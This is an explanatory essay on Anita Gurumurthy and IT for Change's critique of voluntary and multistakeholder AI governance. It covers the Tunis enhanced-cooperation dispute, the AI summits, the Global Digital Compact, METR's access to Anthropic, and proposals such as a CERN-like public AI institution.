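# Anita Gurumurthy's critique of Big Tech–led and multistakeholder AI governance

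## Gurumurthy's work and the institutions she criticises

Anita Gurumurthy is a founding member and the executive director of IT for Change, a non-profit organisation in Bengaluru, India, that works on digital technology and social justice. She writes and campaigns about who should make the rules for data and artificial intelligence (AI). She believes governments should make them, acting together through the United Nations and answerable to their citizens. She argues that voluntary industry pledges, and forums that seat companies beside governments, let the largest technology firms ("Big Tech") shape the rules meant to bind them. Her argument predates the current AI boom and takes much of its vocabulary from the twenty-year dispute over the internet in which it developed.

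### Her work, and who wrote what

The *Internet Policy Review* profile *Anita Gurumurthy* describes her as a scholar-practitioner with more than twenty years in feminist practice, whose organisation, IT for Change, draws on "Southern critiques of mainstream development". "Southern" refers to the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In keeping with this background, Gurumurthy tends to begin with who owns the data and which countries gain from it, whereas much writing on AI governance begins with what a model might do. In a 2020 keynote to a conference on AI, ethics and society, which IT for Change summarises in *Assessing the AI Moment from a Global South Perspective*, she called for frameworks that could deal with data ownership and economic democracy. She is not hostile to the technology as such. IT for Change has built a small AI tool that helps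 English teachers in government schools in Kerala assess their pupils' speech and runs on school desktops without an internet connection.

According to IT for Change, her advisory posts include the UN Secretary-General's ten-member group on technology facilitation, the Paris Peace Forum's working group on algorithmic governance, and a co-chair position in the T20, the network of think tanks that advises the G20. She also belonged to the high-level committee of NETmundial+10, a Brazilian-led process that produced guidelines for multistakeholder collaboration in 2024. In 2016 she spoke at the opening session of the Internet Governance Forum, a body she has criticised for years. She takes part in the kind of meeting she objects to, and she does not oppose all meetings between companies and governments.

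She does much of her campaigning through the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of development organisations, digital rights networks, trade unions and feminist groups. The Internet Governance Forum's *A Global Compact for Digital Justice* (2023) lists Oxfam International and the ETC Group, on whose board Gurumurthy sits, among the coalition's members. According to the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), the coalition exists to give civil society in the Global South, with allies in the North, a common agenda in UN negotiations on digital policy. IT for Change acts as its secretariat. IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum* shows that other staff members, such as Merrin Muhammed Ashraf and Viraj Desai, delivered many of the coalition's statements.

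This makes credit a slightly delicate matter, because much of what circulates as Gurumurthy's position has several authors. Her most frequent co-author is Nandini Chami, the deputy director of IT for Change. Bot Populi's *Anita Gurumurthy*, her author page at an online magazine, lists six essays. Chami co-wrote five of them, and none is by Gurumurthy alone. The main texts on AI and digital governance divide as follows:

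| Author | Texts |
|---|---|
| Gurumurthy alone | The 2020 keynote; a two-part article on the AI economy for openDemocracy (March 2020) |
| Gurumurthy and Chami | A 2023 brief on the Global Digital Compact; essays on the same agreement before and after its adoption in 2024; a March 2026 essay on the AI summits |
| Gurumurthy with other colleagues | An article on AI and the right to development with Deepti Bharthur (2018); an April 2024 article on the Compact with Chami, Shreeja Sen and Ashraf |
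| IT for Change | A response to the UN's AI advisory body (March 2024); the issue brief *AI Governance from the South: Redlines to Baselines* (February 2026) |
| Global Digital Justice Forum | Submissions to UN negotiations, among them those of April 2023 and October 2025 |

Gurumurthy and Chami wrote the 2023 brief, *Global Digital Compact – linchpin for a future multilateralism?* The four-author article is *The Global Digital Compact we need for people and the planet* (2024). IT for Change credits the March 2026 essay, Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk*, to Gurumurthy and Chami. The coalition's October 2025 text, by the Global Digital Justice Forum (2025), gives Gurumurthy's email address for queries, which makes her its contact, not its author. An executive director presumably agrees with what her organisation publishes, but any member of the Forum might have worded its 2023 submission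 differently, because the members put it together over months of discussion.

### What "multistakeholder" can mean

Multilateral governance is rule-making by states acting together, usually through the United Nations or a treaty. One example is the Nagoya Protocol, which Gurumurthy and Chami hold up as a model for data. Under this treaty, those who use genetic resources, such as a plant with medical value, share the benefits with those who provided them. States negotiate and ratify the treaty, and companies can lobby the delegations but have no vote.

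Multistakeholder governance is rule-making or policy discussion in which governments, companies, civil society and technical experts take part, often on a nominally equal footing. The standard example is ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses. The US government oversaw this work until it handed oversight to ICANN's own community of businesses, engineers, user groups and governments, rather than to a UN body. Gurumurthy and Chami object that ICANN is still a corporation under US law, open to political interference from Washington.

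The word "multistakeholder" covers several arrangements, and the differences between them matter for all of Gurumurthy's arguments about AI. Sometimes a government asks companies and others for their views, then decides alone. Sometimes everyone takes part in a discussion, but nobody makes a binding decision. In a body like ICANN, participants who represent no state help make the decisions. Gurumurthy objects most strongly to companies sharing decisions on public policy. She does not object to consultation as such, and the 2023 brief calls for decisions by UN member states, together with a structure through which "people's constituencies" can help set the agenda.

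### The internet summit and the promise of enhanced cooperation

The dispute over which of these arrangements should govern the internet came to a head at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. According to CircleID (2013), one group of governments in Geneva wanted to put the internet's critical resources (domain names, addresses, root servers, protocols) under an intergovernmental body such as the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Another group replied that ICANN and the existing technical organisations worked well and did not need to be replaced.

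The compromise was the Tunis Agenda, which the World Summit on the Information Society adopted in November 2005. Governments affirmed that authority over internet-related public policy is "the sovereign right of States". They also defined internet governance as the joint work of governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", and credited the private sector with the lead in day-to-day operations. One paragraph describes the future Internet Governance Forum as both multilateral and multistakeholder, so the two words did not yet name opposing sides.

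The Forum was the easier part of the bargain. The summit asked the UN Secretary-General to convene it in 2006 and gave it a mandate to discuss public policy, exchange information and, where appropriate, make recommendations, but no power to make decisions.

The harder part was a promise of "enhanced cooperation", a process that would enable governments, "on an equal footing", to carry out their responsibilities in international public policy on the internet, excluding technical operations. The phrase referred to equality among governments, which in 2005 meant above all equality with the United States. It later came to describe companies sitting as the peers of states, so the two sides of this dispute quote it for opposite purposes. The Global Digital Justice Forum used the later sense in its 2023 submission, when it urged the UN to reject the "equal footing" model.

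The Tunis text set early 2006 as the starting date for enhanced cooperation and called for "relevant organizations" to begin and to report every year, but it created no new body and laid down no membership. IT for Change spent years trying to turn the promise into an institution, with Parminder Jeet Singh as its main public voice. By its own account in *Enhanced cooperation and global Internet governance*, it got the subject onto the main programme of the 2008 Internet Governance Forum against resistance. In 2010 it argued that the Forum and enhanced cooperation were "distinct but complementary", a phrase later used in UN resolutions. That year it also proposed a UN committee on internet-related policies, which the Indian government formally requested in 2011. Singh, not Gurumurthy, put the organisation's case to a UN meeting in Geneva in May 2012, in *CSTD meeting on enhanced cooperation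 on pubic policy issues*.

In March 2013 the campaign won a working group, set up by the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development with 22 member states and 20 other members. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, lists the 20 as five each from business, civil society, the technical and academic world, and international organisations. IT for Change called the group a hard-won victory for developing countries, but it finished in 2014 without agreed recommendations. The General Assembly asked for another attempt, and a second group met five times between September 2016 and January 2018 under a Brazilian ambassador, Benedicto Fonseca Filho. It also failed to agree on recommendations. According to the commission's *Report of the Chair of the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2018), members still disagreed about the nature, objectives and scope of the process they were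 supposed to design, and about whether to create a new institution.

In a footnote to the 2023 brief, Gurumurthy and Chami write that the United States and "its Big Tech lobbies" scuttled enhanced cooperation, while the Internet Governance Forum dwindled into a "talk shop" with a pro-corporate slant. They cite earlier writing by Singh and themselves as support.

Some of the independent record fits this. Digital Watch's *CSTD Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2017), a report on the second group's third meeting, says that most developed countries and the industry representatives held that enhanced cooperation was already taking place and that existing multistakeholder processes were adequate. Many developing countries and some civil society members disagreed. Industry therefore favoured the result that a deadlock would produce, but this does not show that industry caused the deadlock.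 Business held only five of the 42 seats in the first group, and the governments that opposed a new institution may have had their own reasons.

William Drake, who served on the UN working group that drafted the definition of internet governance, offered a rival explanation in a July 2025 statement. He argued that the Tunis negotiators had deliberately made the language on enhanced cooperation ambiguous. This let everyone "declare victory and go home", but afterwards they could not agree on what it meant. In practice the two accounts are compatible, because such a vague promise needs a second agreement before anything happens, and anyone who prefers the status quo can refuse to agree. The "talk shop" charge is weaker, at least as a claim that the Forum has declined, since its founders had mostly asked it to hold discussions.

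Twenty years later, the two halves of the Tunis bargain have fared very differently. In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which concluded a review of the summit's results in December 2025, member states made the Internet Governance Forum a permanent UN body with its own secretariat. On enhanced cooperation, they reaffirmed the old wording and recalled that a working group had met. Global Partners Digital (2025), a civil society organisation that followed the talks, reported that developing countries had complained of a governance deficit, with governments and industry in the North increasingly shaping decisions that affect them. The European Union and others defended the multistakeholder model. A proposal for a separate governmental segment within the Forum became a dialogue among governments in which all stakeholders take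 part.

### From the internet to AI

After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, governments addressed AI through a series of summits, each with its own host, and a slower process at the United Nations. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty and cooperation* traces the summits, and Bot Populi covers the company pledges.

- November 2023, Bletchley Park, United Kingdom: 29 governments, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on developing AI safely. Britain announced an AI Safety Institute to test models.
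- May 2024, Seoul: ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate through their safety institutes. Sixteen companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks for measuring risk and to hold back models that crossed a threshold of intolerable risk.
- September 2024, New York: UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that covers data and AI and commits them to a global dialogue on AI governance.
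- February 2025, Paris: 61 countries signed a declaration that gave more room to innovation and access. The United States and the United Kingdom declined.
- August 2025, New York: the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to assess evidence on risks and opportunities, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- February 2026, New Delhi: 88 countries endorsed a non-binding declaration by Research ICT Africa's count, more than 90 by Bot Populi's. The United States and China were both among them.

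None of these steps placed a legal duty on an AI company. Binding law has come from individual jurisdictions, most prominently in the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Seoul pledges were voluntary commitments. Companies made promises about their own conduct and would carry them out themselves, so the pledges do not fit neatly under consultation, discussion or shared decision. Gurumurthy treats voluntary commitment as a separate failing.

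The Global Dialogue is closer to the Internet Governance Forum. The United Nations (2026) describes it as a platform where governments and "relevant stakeholders" discuss cooperation and share good practice, and it has no power to make rules. More than 3,000 people attended its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society and research, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Far more states attended than signed any of the summits' declarations. The session produced a summary by its two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, and set the next meeting for May 2027 in New York.

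## Why she opposes voluntary rules and equal standing for companies

The Global Dialogue brings governments and companies together but has no power to make rules. Gurumurthy was criticising forums of that kind long before they took up AI. She objects to companies sharing public decisions as the equals of governments, and to companies making promises where there ought to be law. These objections are easy to confuse, but each needs its own argument, because a forum could seat companies as equals and still produce binding rules, and a company can make a promise without sitting in any forum.

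### A stake and a mandate

Gurumurthy makes the first argument most fully in an essay for Bot Populi, *Rescuing Our Common Agenda from the Post-democratic Abyss* (2022). Her author page at the magazine omits it, but the annual report of IT for Change (2022) credits this one to Gurumurthy alone, with a date of 19 January 2022. Read together with the 2023 brief on the Global Digital Compact that she signed with Chami, it yields an argument in five steps:

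1. Rules that bind the public need a mandate from the people they govern.
2. A stake in an issue is an interest in how it turns out, and an interest is not a mandate.
3. When participants of very unequal power have equal seats, the strongest set the agenda.
4. If discussion has no route to binding rules, whatever companies already do remains the rule.
5. Companies should therefore not decide public policy as the equals of governments.

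The first two premises rest on a distinction between citizens and stakeholders. Citizens have a say because they must live under the rules, whereas stakeholders have one because of a professional, technical or financial interest in the subject, and need not have been chosen to represent anyone else. Gurumurthy borrows a remark from the activist scholar Michael Gurstein, who granted that "people" make the decisions in stakeholder groups, but only in the trivial sense that the groups consist of people.

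Taggart and Abraham, in *Norm dynamics in a post-hegemonic world*, describe a rival principle, multistakeholderism, as the norm that everyone who affects a global public problem, or is affected by it, should help address it. On that view, an AI developer should take part in governance because of what it does, even if nobody elected it. This seems right, but a duty to help with a problem doesn't obviously bring a right to vote on the remedy. A factory that pollutes a river has to help clean it up, and few people would conclude that it should co-write the discharge limit. Gurumurthy and Chami make a similar point when they cite research on the "deep conflict of interest" that arises when corporations take part in policymaking on an equal footing with states.

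The argument applies to civil society as well. Nobody elected IT for Change, and the second premise gives it no more of a mandate than it gives Google. Gurumurthy and Chami seem to accept this, since they would let people's groups help set the agenda and leave the decisions to governments. (Whether every government has a mandate from its own people is a harder problem for them.)

### Jack Ma, Melinda Gates and "Our Common Agenda"

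The 2022 essay applies this reasoning to the United Nations. In 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, co-chaired by Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, and Melinda Gates, then co-chair of the Gates Foundation. In 2021 Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a plan for renewing the UN that called for a Global Digital Compact. Gurumurthy argues that the Ma–Gates panel inspired the plan's vision of digital cooperation.

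She agrees with much of the plan's account of the problem. By her account, Guterres recognised that commercial interests dominate internet governance, and that large technology companies settle difficult social questions without responsibilities to match their profits. She objects to his solution, a multistakeholder process towards the Compact, and to his view that governing global public goods required no new institutions. She calls this "more of the same", and points out that UNCTAD concluded in the same year that data governance most likely did need a new global framework. By her reasoning, two people with a stake and no mandate helped to frame the subject early on, and the process that followed did not settle how anyone would restrain the companies.

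The case is suggestive, but it shows access more clearly than influence. Gurumurthy infers the panel's effect largely from who chaired it, and traces no particular recommendation to Ma or Gates. *Our Common Agenda* also proposed a Digital Development Tax, which one would hardly expect from a plan that the technology industry had captured. As Chami describes it, the tax would put a share of profits into a common fund for digital development. She and Gurumurthy endorsed it in 2023.

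In the 2023 brief, Gurumurthy and Chami warned that multistakeholder consultations on the Compact would probably entrench "elite capture" without institutional checks. But in a 2025 interview with Bot Populi, Chami called the finished Compact one of the biggest positive developments in the field. She said governments had sat down together and recognised that data and AI governance needed institutions. The warning may have been too gloomy. Alternatively, the governments' final negotiations may have corrected for the earlier consultations, which would fit Gurumurthy's view of where decisions belong. If so, equal seats do less damage early in a process than the brief suggests, provided that governments take the final decision.

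### From owning the technology to shaping the rules

Gurumurthy applied the argument to AI in *Reframing AI Governance through a Political Economy Lens* (Gurumurthy and Bharthur, 2023). She and Bharthur wrote the paper for the first meeting of the UN's AI advisory body, itself a multistakeholder group. They drew on a roundtable that IT for Change held in June 2023 with the Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy organisation.

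A political-economy analysis examines who owns the things an industry depends on and what other power that ownership brings. In her 2022 essay, Gurumurthy claimed that dominance in digital technology lets companies frame policy in health, education, transport and finance. This reasoning extends easily to AI. Building a leading model takes enormous computing power, a great deal of data and scarce specialists. Governments need to understand such models to regulate them, and the companies that have all three inputs hold much of that knowledge, so their control of the inputs can give them some control over the rules.

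Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, studied regulatory capture in US AI policy. They define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, four of them with European experts. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not contact anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a list of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most for AI.

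| Form of influence | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer attention towards some problems and away from others, and set default standards and measurements |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies and trade associations lobby legislators, hold private meetings and host events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies direct research agendas or promote particular researchers, who then influence policymakers |
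| Information management | 9 | Companies know more than governments and choose what to release |

The first row supports Gurumurthy's third premise, and so do public records. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Only three interviewees discussed using AI policy to affect competition, while most worried about weak or absent rules. This is evidence against the popular theory that big companies want heavy regulation to keep out smaller rivals.

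Yet most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues warn against claiming capture while the debate is still open, partly because people disagree about what the public interest is. Their interviewees named 14 goals for regulation. Gurumurthy and Chami go further than this evidence when they write of "powerful corporations calling the shots". The study also describes early 2024, before the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI, and it reports the impressions of people outside the companies.

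More awkwardly for her argument, these interviews were about ordinary law-making, where companies set the agenda despite having no vote. The third premise therefore looks true, but companies' influence doesn't depend only on equal seats, and removing those seats would close only one of several routes to it. Chami more or less concedes this in the 2025 interview. When states negotiated the international tobacco convention, she says, corporate power still came in "under other hats", as civil society or philanthropy. Her complaint about digital forums is more specifically that something in the way they work actively prevents anyone from framing an agenda for rules.

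Defenders of the companies' role reply that regulators need their expertise. Wei and colleagues agree that some industry participation is "inevitable and desirable" for this reason. But the need for expertise justifies consulting companies, not giving them a share in the decision, just as a court that needs an engineer's testimony doesn't have to put the engineer on the jury. The main difficulty comes when nobody else can check the companies' advice. Wei and colleagues suggest building technical capacity in government and civil society and funding research independently of industry, which would make it safer for regulators to keep using that advice.

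The New Delhi summit of February 2026 is relevant to Gurumurthy's fourth premise, about discussion with no route to rules. As the premise predicts, the summit's non-binding declaration left companies free to carry on as before. But countries endorsed the text, so its weakness can't by itself show that giving companies seats was the cause. Another explanation comes from Reis (2025), who draws on the theory of international political economy in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* to argue that states often have reasons to rely on powerful corporations rather than constrain them. A government that hopes for data centres and investment may not want a binding rule, regardless of who else takes part in the talks.

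### Promises without penalties

The second argument is about voluntary commitments, and it needs fewer steps:

1. AI companies profit from expansion, and safeguards can slow expansion down.
2. A company that drops a promise no law backs pays no legal penalty.
3. Such promises can make legislation look less urgent, which gives companies time.
4. Voluntary commitments therefore cannot take the place of law.

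Gurumurthy's texts support these premises unevenly. Chami states the first most directly when she objects to talk of partnership that ignores the tension between "the profit imperative and the interests of the people". The second underlies the 2023 brief's demand for mandatory adherence to human rights in AI development, with penalties for corporations that escape accountability. On the third, Gurumurthy writes in her 2022 essay that leaving such questions to platforms' voluntary ethical standards perpetuates the status quo, but neither text identifies a pending law and shows that a promise delayed it. Wei and colleagues give some indirect support, reporting that many companies that favour AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

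In the brief, Gurumurthy and Chami say that the Christchurch Call of 2019 demonstrates the "inefficacy" of multistakeholder approaches to hate and extreme speech. Governments and technology companies made commitments under the Call after a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in New Zealand. Gurumurthy and Chami support their claim with one reference and no figures. The Call's stated aim covered only terrorist and violent extremist content, so the persistence of hate speech on social media doesn't show that the signatories broke their commitments.

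A newer example fits her argument better. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security alongside ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Governments and companies signed the same text, and the words "where appropriate" leave companies considerable room to decide when testing applies. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, and because the text is voluntary, it does not apply to them. It is too early to know whether the signatories will keep their promises.

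Voluntary arrangements can nevertheless produce substantive outside scrutiny. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave unusual access to METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

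Under the terms of access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable worry, and a public regulator might well keep the same material confidential, but outsiders now have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

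METR has also used its access to criticise Anthropic's risk reports. In a review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) said that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because a survey Anthropic relied on gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. In its review of the next report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

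These reviews weaken any claim that voluntary oversight is merely for show, because a company let critics in and the public learned things it would not otherwise have known. They do less to weaken the second premise, about what happens when a company changes its mind. METR saw the evidence because Anthropic agreed to show it. METR cannot demand to come back, inspect a rival that refuses, or order anyone to stop. Anthropic also set its own threshold. Gurumurthy's conclusion still holds in a modest form. Voluntary access can inform the public, and perhaps a future regulator, but the company decides how much access to give.

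### Being heard and having a vote

In the 2025 interview, Chami says she wants civil society in the room and heard by governments, and she asks campaigners to say that instead of calling for "an equal footing" for every stakeholder. She is answering a common argument for multistakeholder forums: if companies and campaigners leave the room, governments will bargain in secret, as they do at the World Trade Organization, where outsiders may not know what text is under negotiation. Governments can publish drafts, take evidence and hold open hearings, and still make the decision themselves.

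This answers the objection in principle, but it doesn't guarantee that governments will be so open in practice, and it can be hard to separate being heard from sharing in the decision. Chami herself worried about an informal "sounding board" of stakeholders that advised the diplomats running the UN's 2025 review of the information-society summit. The board was meant to connect the diplomats with particular constituencies. She said that if it became a place for building consensus, it could reinforce the views that already dominated.

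A milder objection is that the multistakeholder model should be repaired by adding seats for poorer countries, small organisations and people harmed by technology. According to Chami, the official summary of a UN event in July 2025 took this view, treating wider participation as the way to make multistakeholderism work better. She asks whether presence is enough. Wider participation would probably help with agenda-setting, and Wei and colleagues recommend it, particularly in the early stages of policy. But even perfectly balanced attendance gives no one a mandate, and it doesn't change company practice if the forum has no route to a binding rule.

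Defenders can also point to the internet, which companies, engineers and user groups have helped run with some success. Chami accepts that this worked for what she calls the internet's "address book", where people joined voluntarily and technical volunteers did much of the work. She thinks it unreasonable to settle human rights, security and data flows the same way. Her point applies fairly well to AI, because a company and the people its model harms may want opposite things, while two networks that want to exchange traffic both gain from a common address system.

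Her distinction explains most of IT for Change's own conduct, which otherwise looks inconsistent. In the organisation's 2021–22 annual report, *About the Organization*, the staff boast of taking "the fight against multistakeholderism to Davos". In the same year they co-organised a panel at the Internet Governance Forum that included Meta's public policy staff, pressed Meta directly to redesign its platforms, and helped to draft a working paper on AI governance for the Paris Peace Forum. None of this gave a company a vote on public policy. The panel was a discussion, and pressing Meta to redesign its platforms was ordinary campaigning. Gurumurthy and Bharthur's paper for the UN's advisory body didn't give companies a vote either, and that body could only give advice.

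Gurumurthy's seat on the high-level committee of NETmundial+10 is harder to reconcile with her critique. There she worked alongside governments and other participants, helping to write non-binding guidelines for the multistakeholder model she criticises. She may have thought it better to improve the guidelines than to leave them to others, though a company could give the same reason for taking its seat.

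## The public and multilateral authority she proposes

Gurumurthy would let companies speak and leave the decisions to governments, so she also has to explain what governments should decide. IT for Change gave an answer for AI in March 2024, when it responded to the interim report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on the subject. It called the report an important starting point, but wanted more:

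- binding liability for states as well as companies
- accountability that the law sets, in place of private contracts
- a global framework for governing data
- public finance for computing power
- a right for people to refuse some uses of AI

IT for Change wants the law to decide who is liable for which harm, whatever companies have agreed in their contracts. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic tool that a small firm has built on a large company's model. Contracts among the three settle who bears the loss if the tool fails, but the patient has signed none of them. Assigning liability by law is difficult in practice. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions, including the Global Digital Justice Forum, ask governments to work on problems that strain existing liability law, such as how to trace a harm to a particular design choice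 or divide responsibility among the many companies behind one product.

Gurumurthy wants rules on who gains from data as well as on privacy. The UN AI Advisory Body invited her to a consultation in May 2024. In *Data Considerations for the UN AI Advisory Body's Report*, Gurumurthy and Ashraf proposed a differentiated regime for data sharing, with controls to stop free-riding on public data.

Gurumurthy and Chami illustrate this concern with genetic data in an August 2024 essay for Bot Populi. Laboratories now post genetic sequences in open databases that anyone can use anonymously, so a company can work from a plant's sequence without touching the plant and avoid the benefit-sharing that the Nagoya Protocol requires. The example supports their claim that open access favours whoever has the laboratories. It also shows that a change in technology can open a way around a binding treaty. In 2024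 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention responded with the Cali Fund. Companies that profit from sequence data should pay into it, but the decision doesn't oblige them to.

In the August essay, Gurumurthy and Chami use African languages as part of their case for public finance. Meta had announced a model that could translate 200 languages, 54 of them African. According to Gurumurthy and Chami, local organisations such as Ghana NLP and Lesan outperformed it in Amharic, Tigrinya and two dialects of Twi, but the announcement still drove investment away from local firms. A few languages are weak evidence for a general rule, though it's plausible that a famous company's announcement can scare off investors before anyone has compared the products.

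Gurumurthy and Chami therefore want an international research institution with its own computers. Their model is CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission to the first Dialogue, describes a network of research centres around a central hub. CERN's annual budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs, while the largest technology companies each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and equipment. A public institution with CERN's budget could not match these companies' leading models, but it might do better with the cheaper, locally useful models that the Forum calls "fair and frugal".

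The right to refuse AI does the most to make the proposal democratic. The Forum asks for moratoria on buying and using high-risk AI until safeguards exist, and for bans on uses incompatible with human rights law. It also recommends the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 environmental treaty, as a model for public participation. Under it, people who live near a planned incinerator can see the documents, comment before the authority decides, and challenge the decision in court. A similar rule for AI might let people on welfare examine the risk assessment of a fraud-detection system before their government bought it, without needing a seat at the UN.

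Public authority over AI can also be neither democratic nor multilateral. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce issued an export-control directive that made Anthropic disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide for 18 days. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the government imposed and reversed the suspension at its own discretion, without a statutory process. The directive constrained a leading company more than any summit declaration has, but other countries had no vote on it.

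### Common but differentiated responsibilities

In its submission, the Forum asks states to recognise common but differentiated responsibilities, a principle from climate law, as a "ground norm" of AI governance. Under this principle, all states share a duty, but those that contributed most to the problem and gained most from it carry more of that duty. In the 1992 UN climate convention, states agreed that a listed group of industrialised countries should take the lead. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions limits for those countries and none for developing countries. The 2015 Paris Agreement softened the division by having every country set its own target, but rich countries must still help poorer ones pay for theirs.

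The Forum justifies the principle by citing the lasting effects of extraction in the digital economy, which it says fall disproportionately on the South. It doesn't say which duties each state would have, but Gurumurthy's other texts suggest how they might be divided.

Rich states would have to hold the AI firms they host accountable for harm they do abroad. The April 2024 article for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, criticizes the draft Compact for leaving out such "extraterritorial obligations". In their October 2024 essay for Bot Populi, Gurumurthy and Chami also want rich states to treat the UN aid target of 0.7% of national income as a minimum. The main donor countries gave 0.37% in 2023.

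A poorer state that supplies data, and often the workers who label it, would have its own duties to protect those workers and to assess risky systems before its agencies used them. In return, it could set the terms on which data left the country, and could expect a share of the gains and public money for its own computing.

The analogy works well for ability to pay, but less well for measuring responsibility. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from, so negotiators can add up emissions and argue about shares. AI has no such unit, and Gurumurthy and Chami themselves point out in the August essay that the world has no accepted framework for valuing data. AI's harms are also harder to assign to a territory when one product may depend on American software, Taiwanese chips and Kenyan data workers.

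If negotiators copied the old climate lists, China would be among the countries receiving help, because climate law has treated it as a developing country. Yet China is one of the two leading AI powers. According to the South Centre article, China and the United States together account for about 90% of the market value of the largest digital platforms.

Lighter duties for poorer states could also be risky if they meant weaker safety rules, because a company could release a dangerous model from one of those states and people could use it anywhere. It seems fair to give poorer states more time and money to set up a regulator. The principle is therefore more convincing as a way to divide the cost of safety than as a way to decide how much safety each country should require.

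### The Compact she wanted and the one states adopted

In the April 2024 article, the four authors welcomed the draft Global Digital Compact's proposals for a scientific panel on AI and a UN service that would advise governments and companies on human rights in technology. States kept both proposals. In August, with negotiations near their end, Gurumurthy and Chami listed four "non-negotiables". Their October essay describes how the adopted text dealt with most of these.

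| Demand in August 2024 | Adopted text, September 2024 |
|---|---|
| International public finance for digital infrastructure in the South, with a tax on platform companies as one option | Relies first on private investment and on blends of public and private money |
| Freedom for each state to choose its approach to cross-border data flows | Promotes "interoperable" data governance, but creates a UN working group to consider principles, benefit-sharing and data flows |
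| Commitments on labour, the environment and everyone's right to benefit from science in AI value chains | Commits to human rights in AI, but without the full account of those rights that Gurumurthy and Chami wanted |
| Clear norms on which stakeholders are relevant to which issue | Creates multistakeholder bodies and leaves campaigners to press for protection against capture by Big Tech |

The demand on data came closest to being met. Gurumurthy and Chami called the working group's task "laudable", but objected to the word "interoperable". They argue that computer systems need common formats to exchange data, but countries don't need a common policy on who may use the data and who profits from it. The group was due to send recommendations to the General Assembly session that opened in September 2026.

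Gurumurthy and Chami got much less on finance. They argue that private lenders charge developing countries too much and that private investment would further concentrate power in Big Tech, but the adopted text took the market-first approach. Although they had set out non-negotiables, they did not walk away. In October they accepted that the Compact was here "with all its imperfections" and asked campaigners to use it.

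### Company scientists on the UN panel

In February 2025 several members of the Forum, including IT for Change, answered a UN survey on the design of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. According to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*, they asked the UN to exclude industry-backed actors, build on human rights, and deliver enforceable accountability instead of symbolic advisory bodies.

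The UN did not exclude industry from its panel. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) bars UN employees from the panel but not company employees. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists 40 experts, including staff of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. The panel also can't deliver enforceable accountability, because its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

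On paper, the panel came a little closer to meeting the demand for openness, but by July 2026 Tucker and colleagues had found no published declarations of its members' interests. The panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave. Tucker and colleagues say this isn't evidence of capture, but they want the panel to publish the declarations and set up a committee with rules on when members must step aside. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

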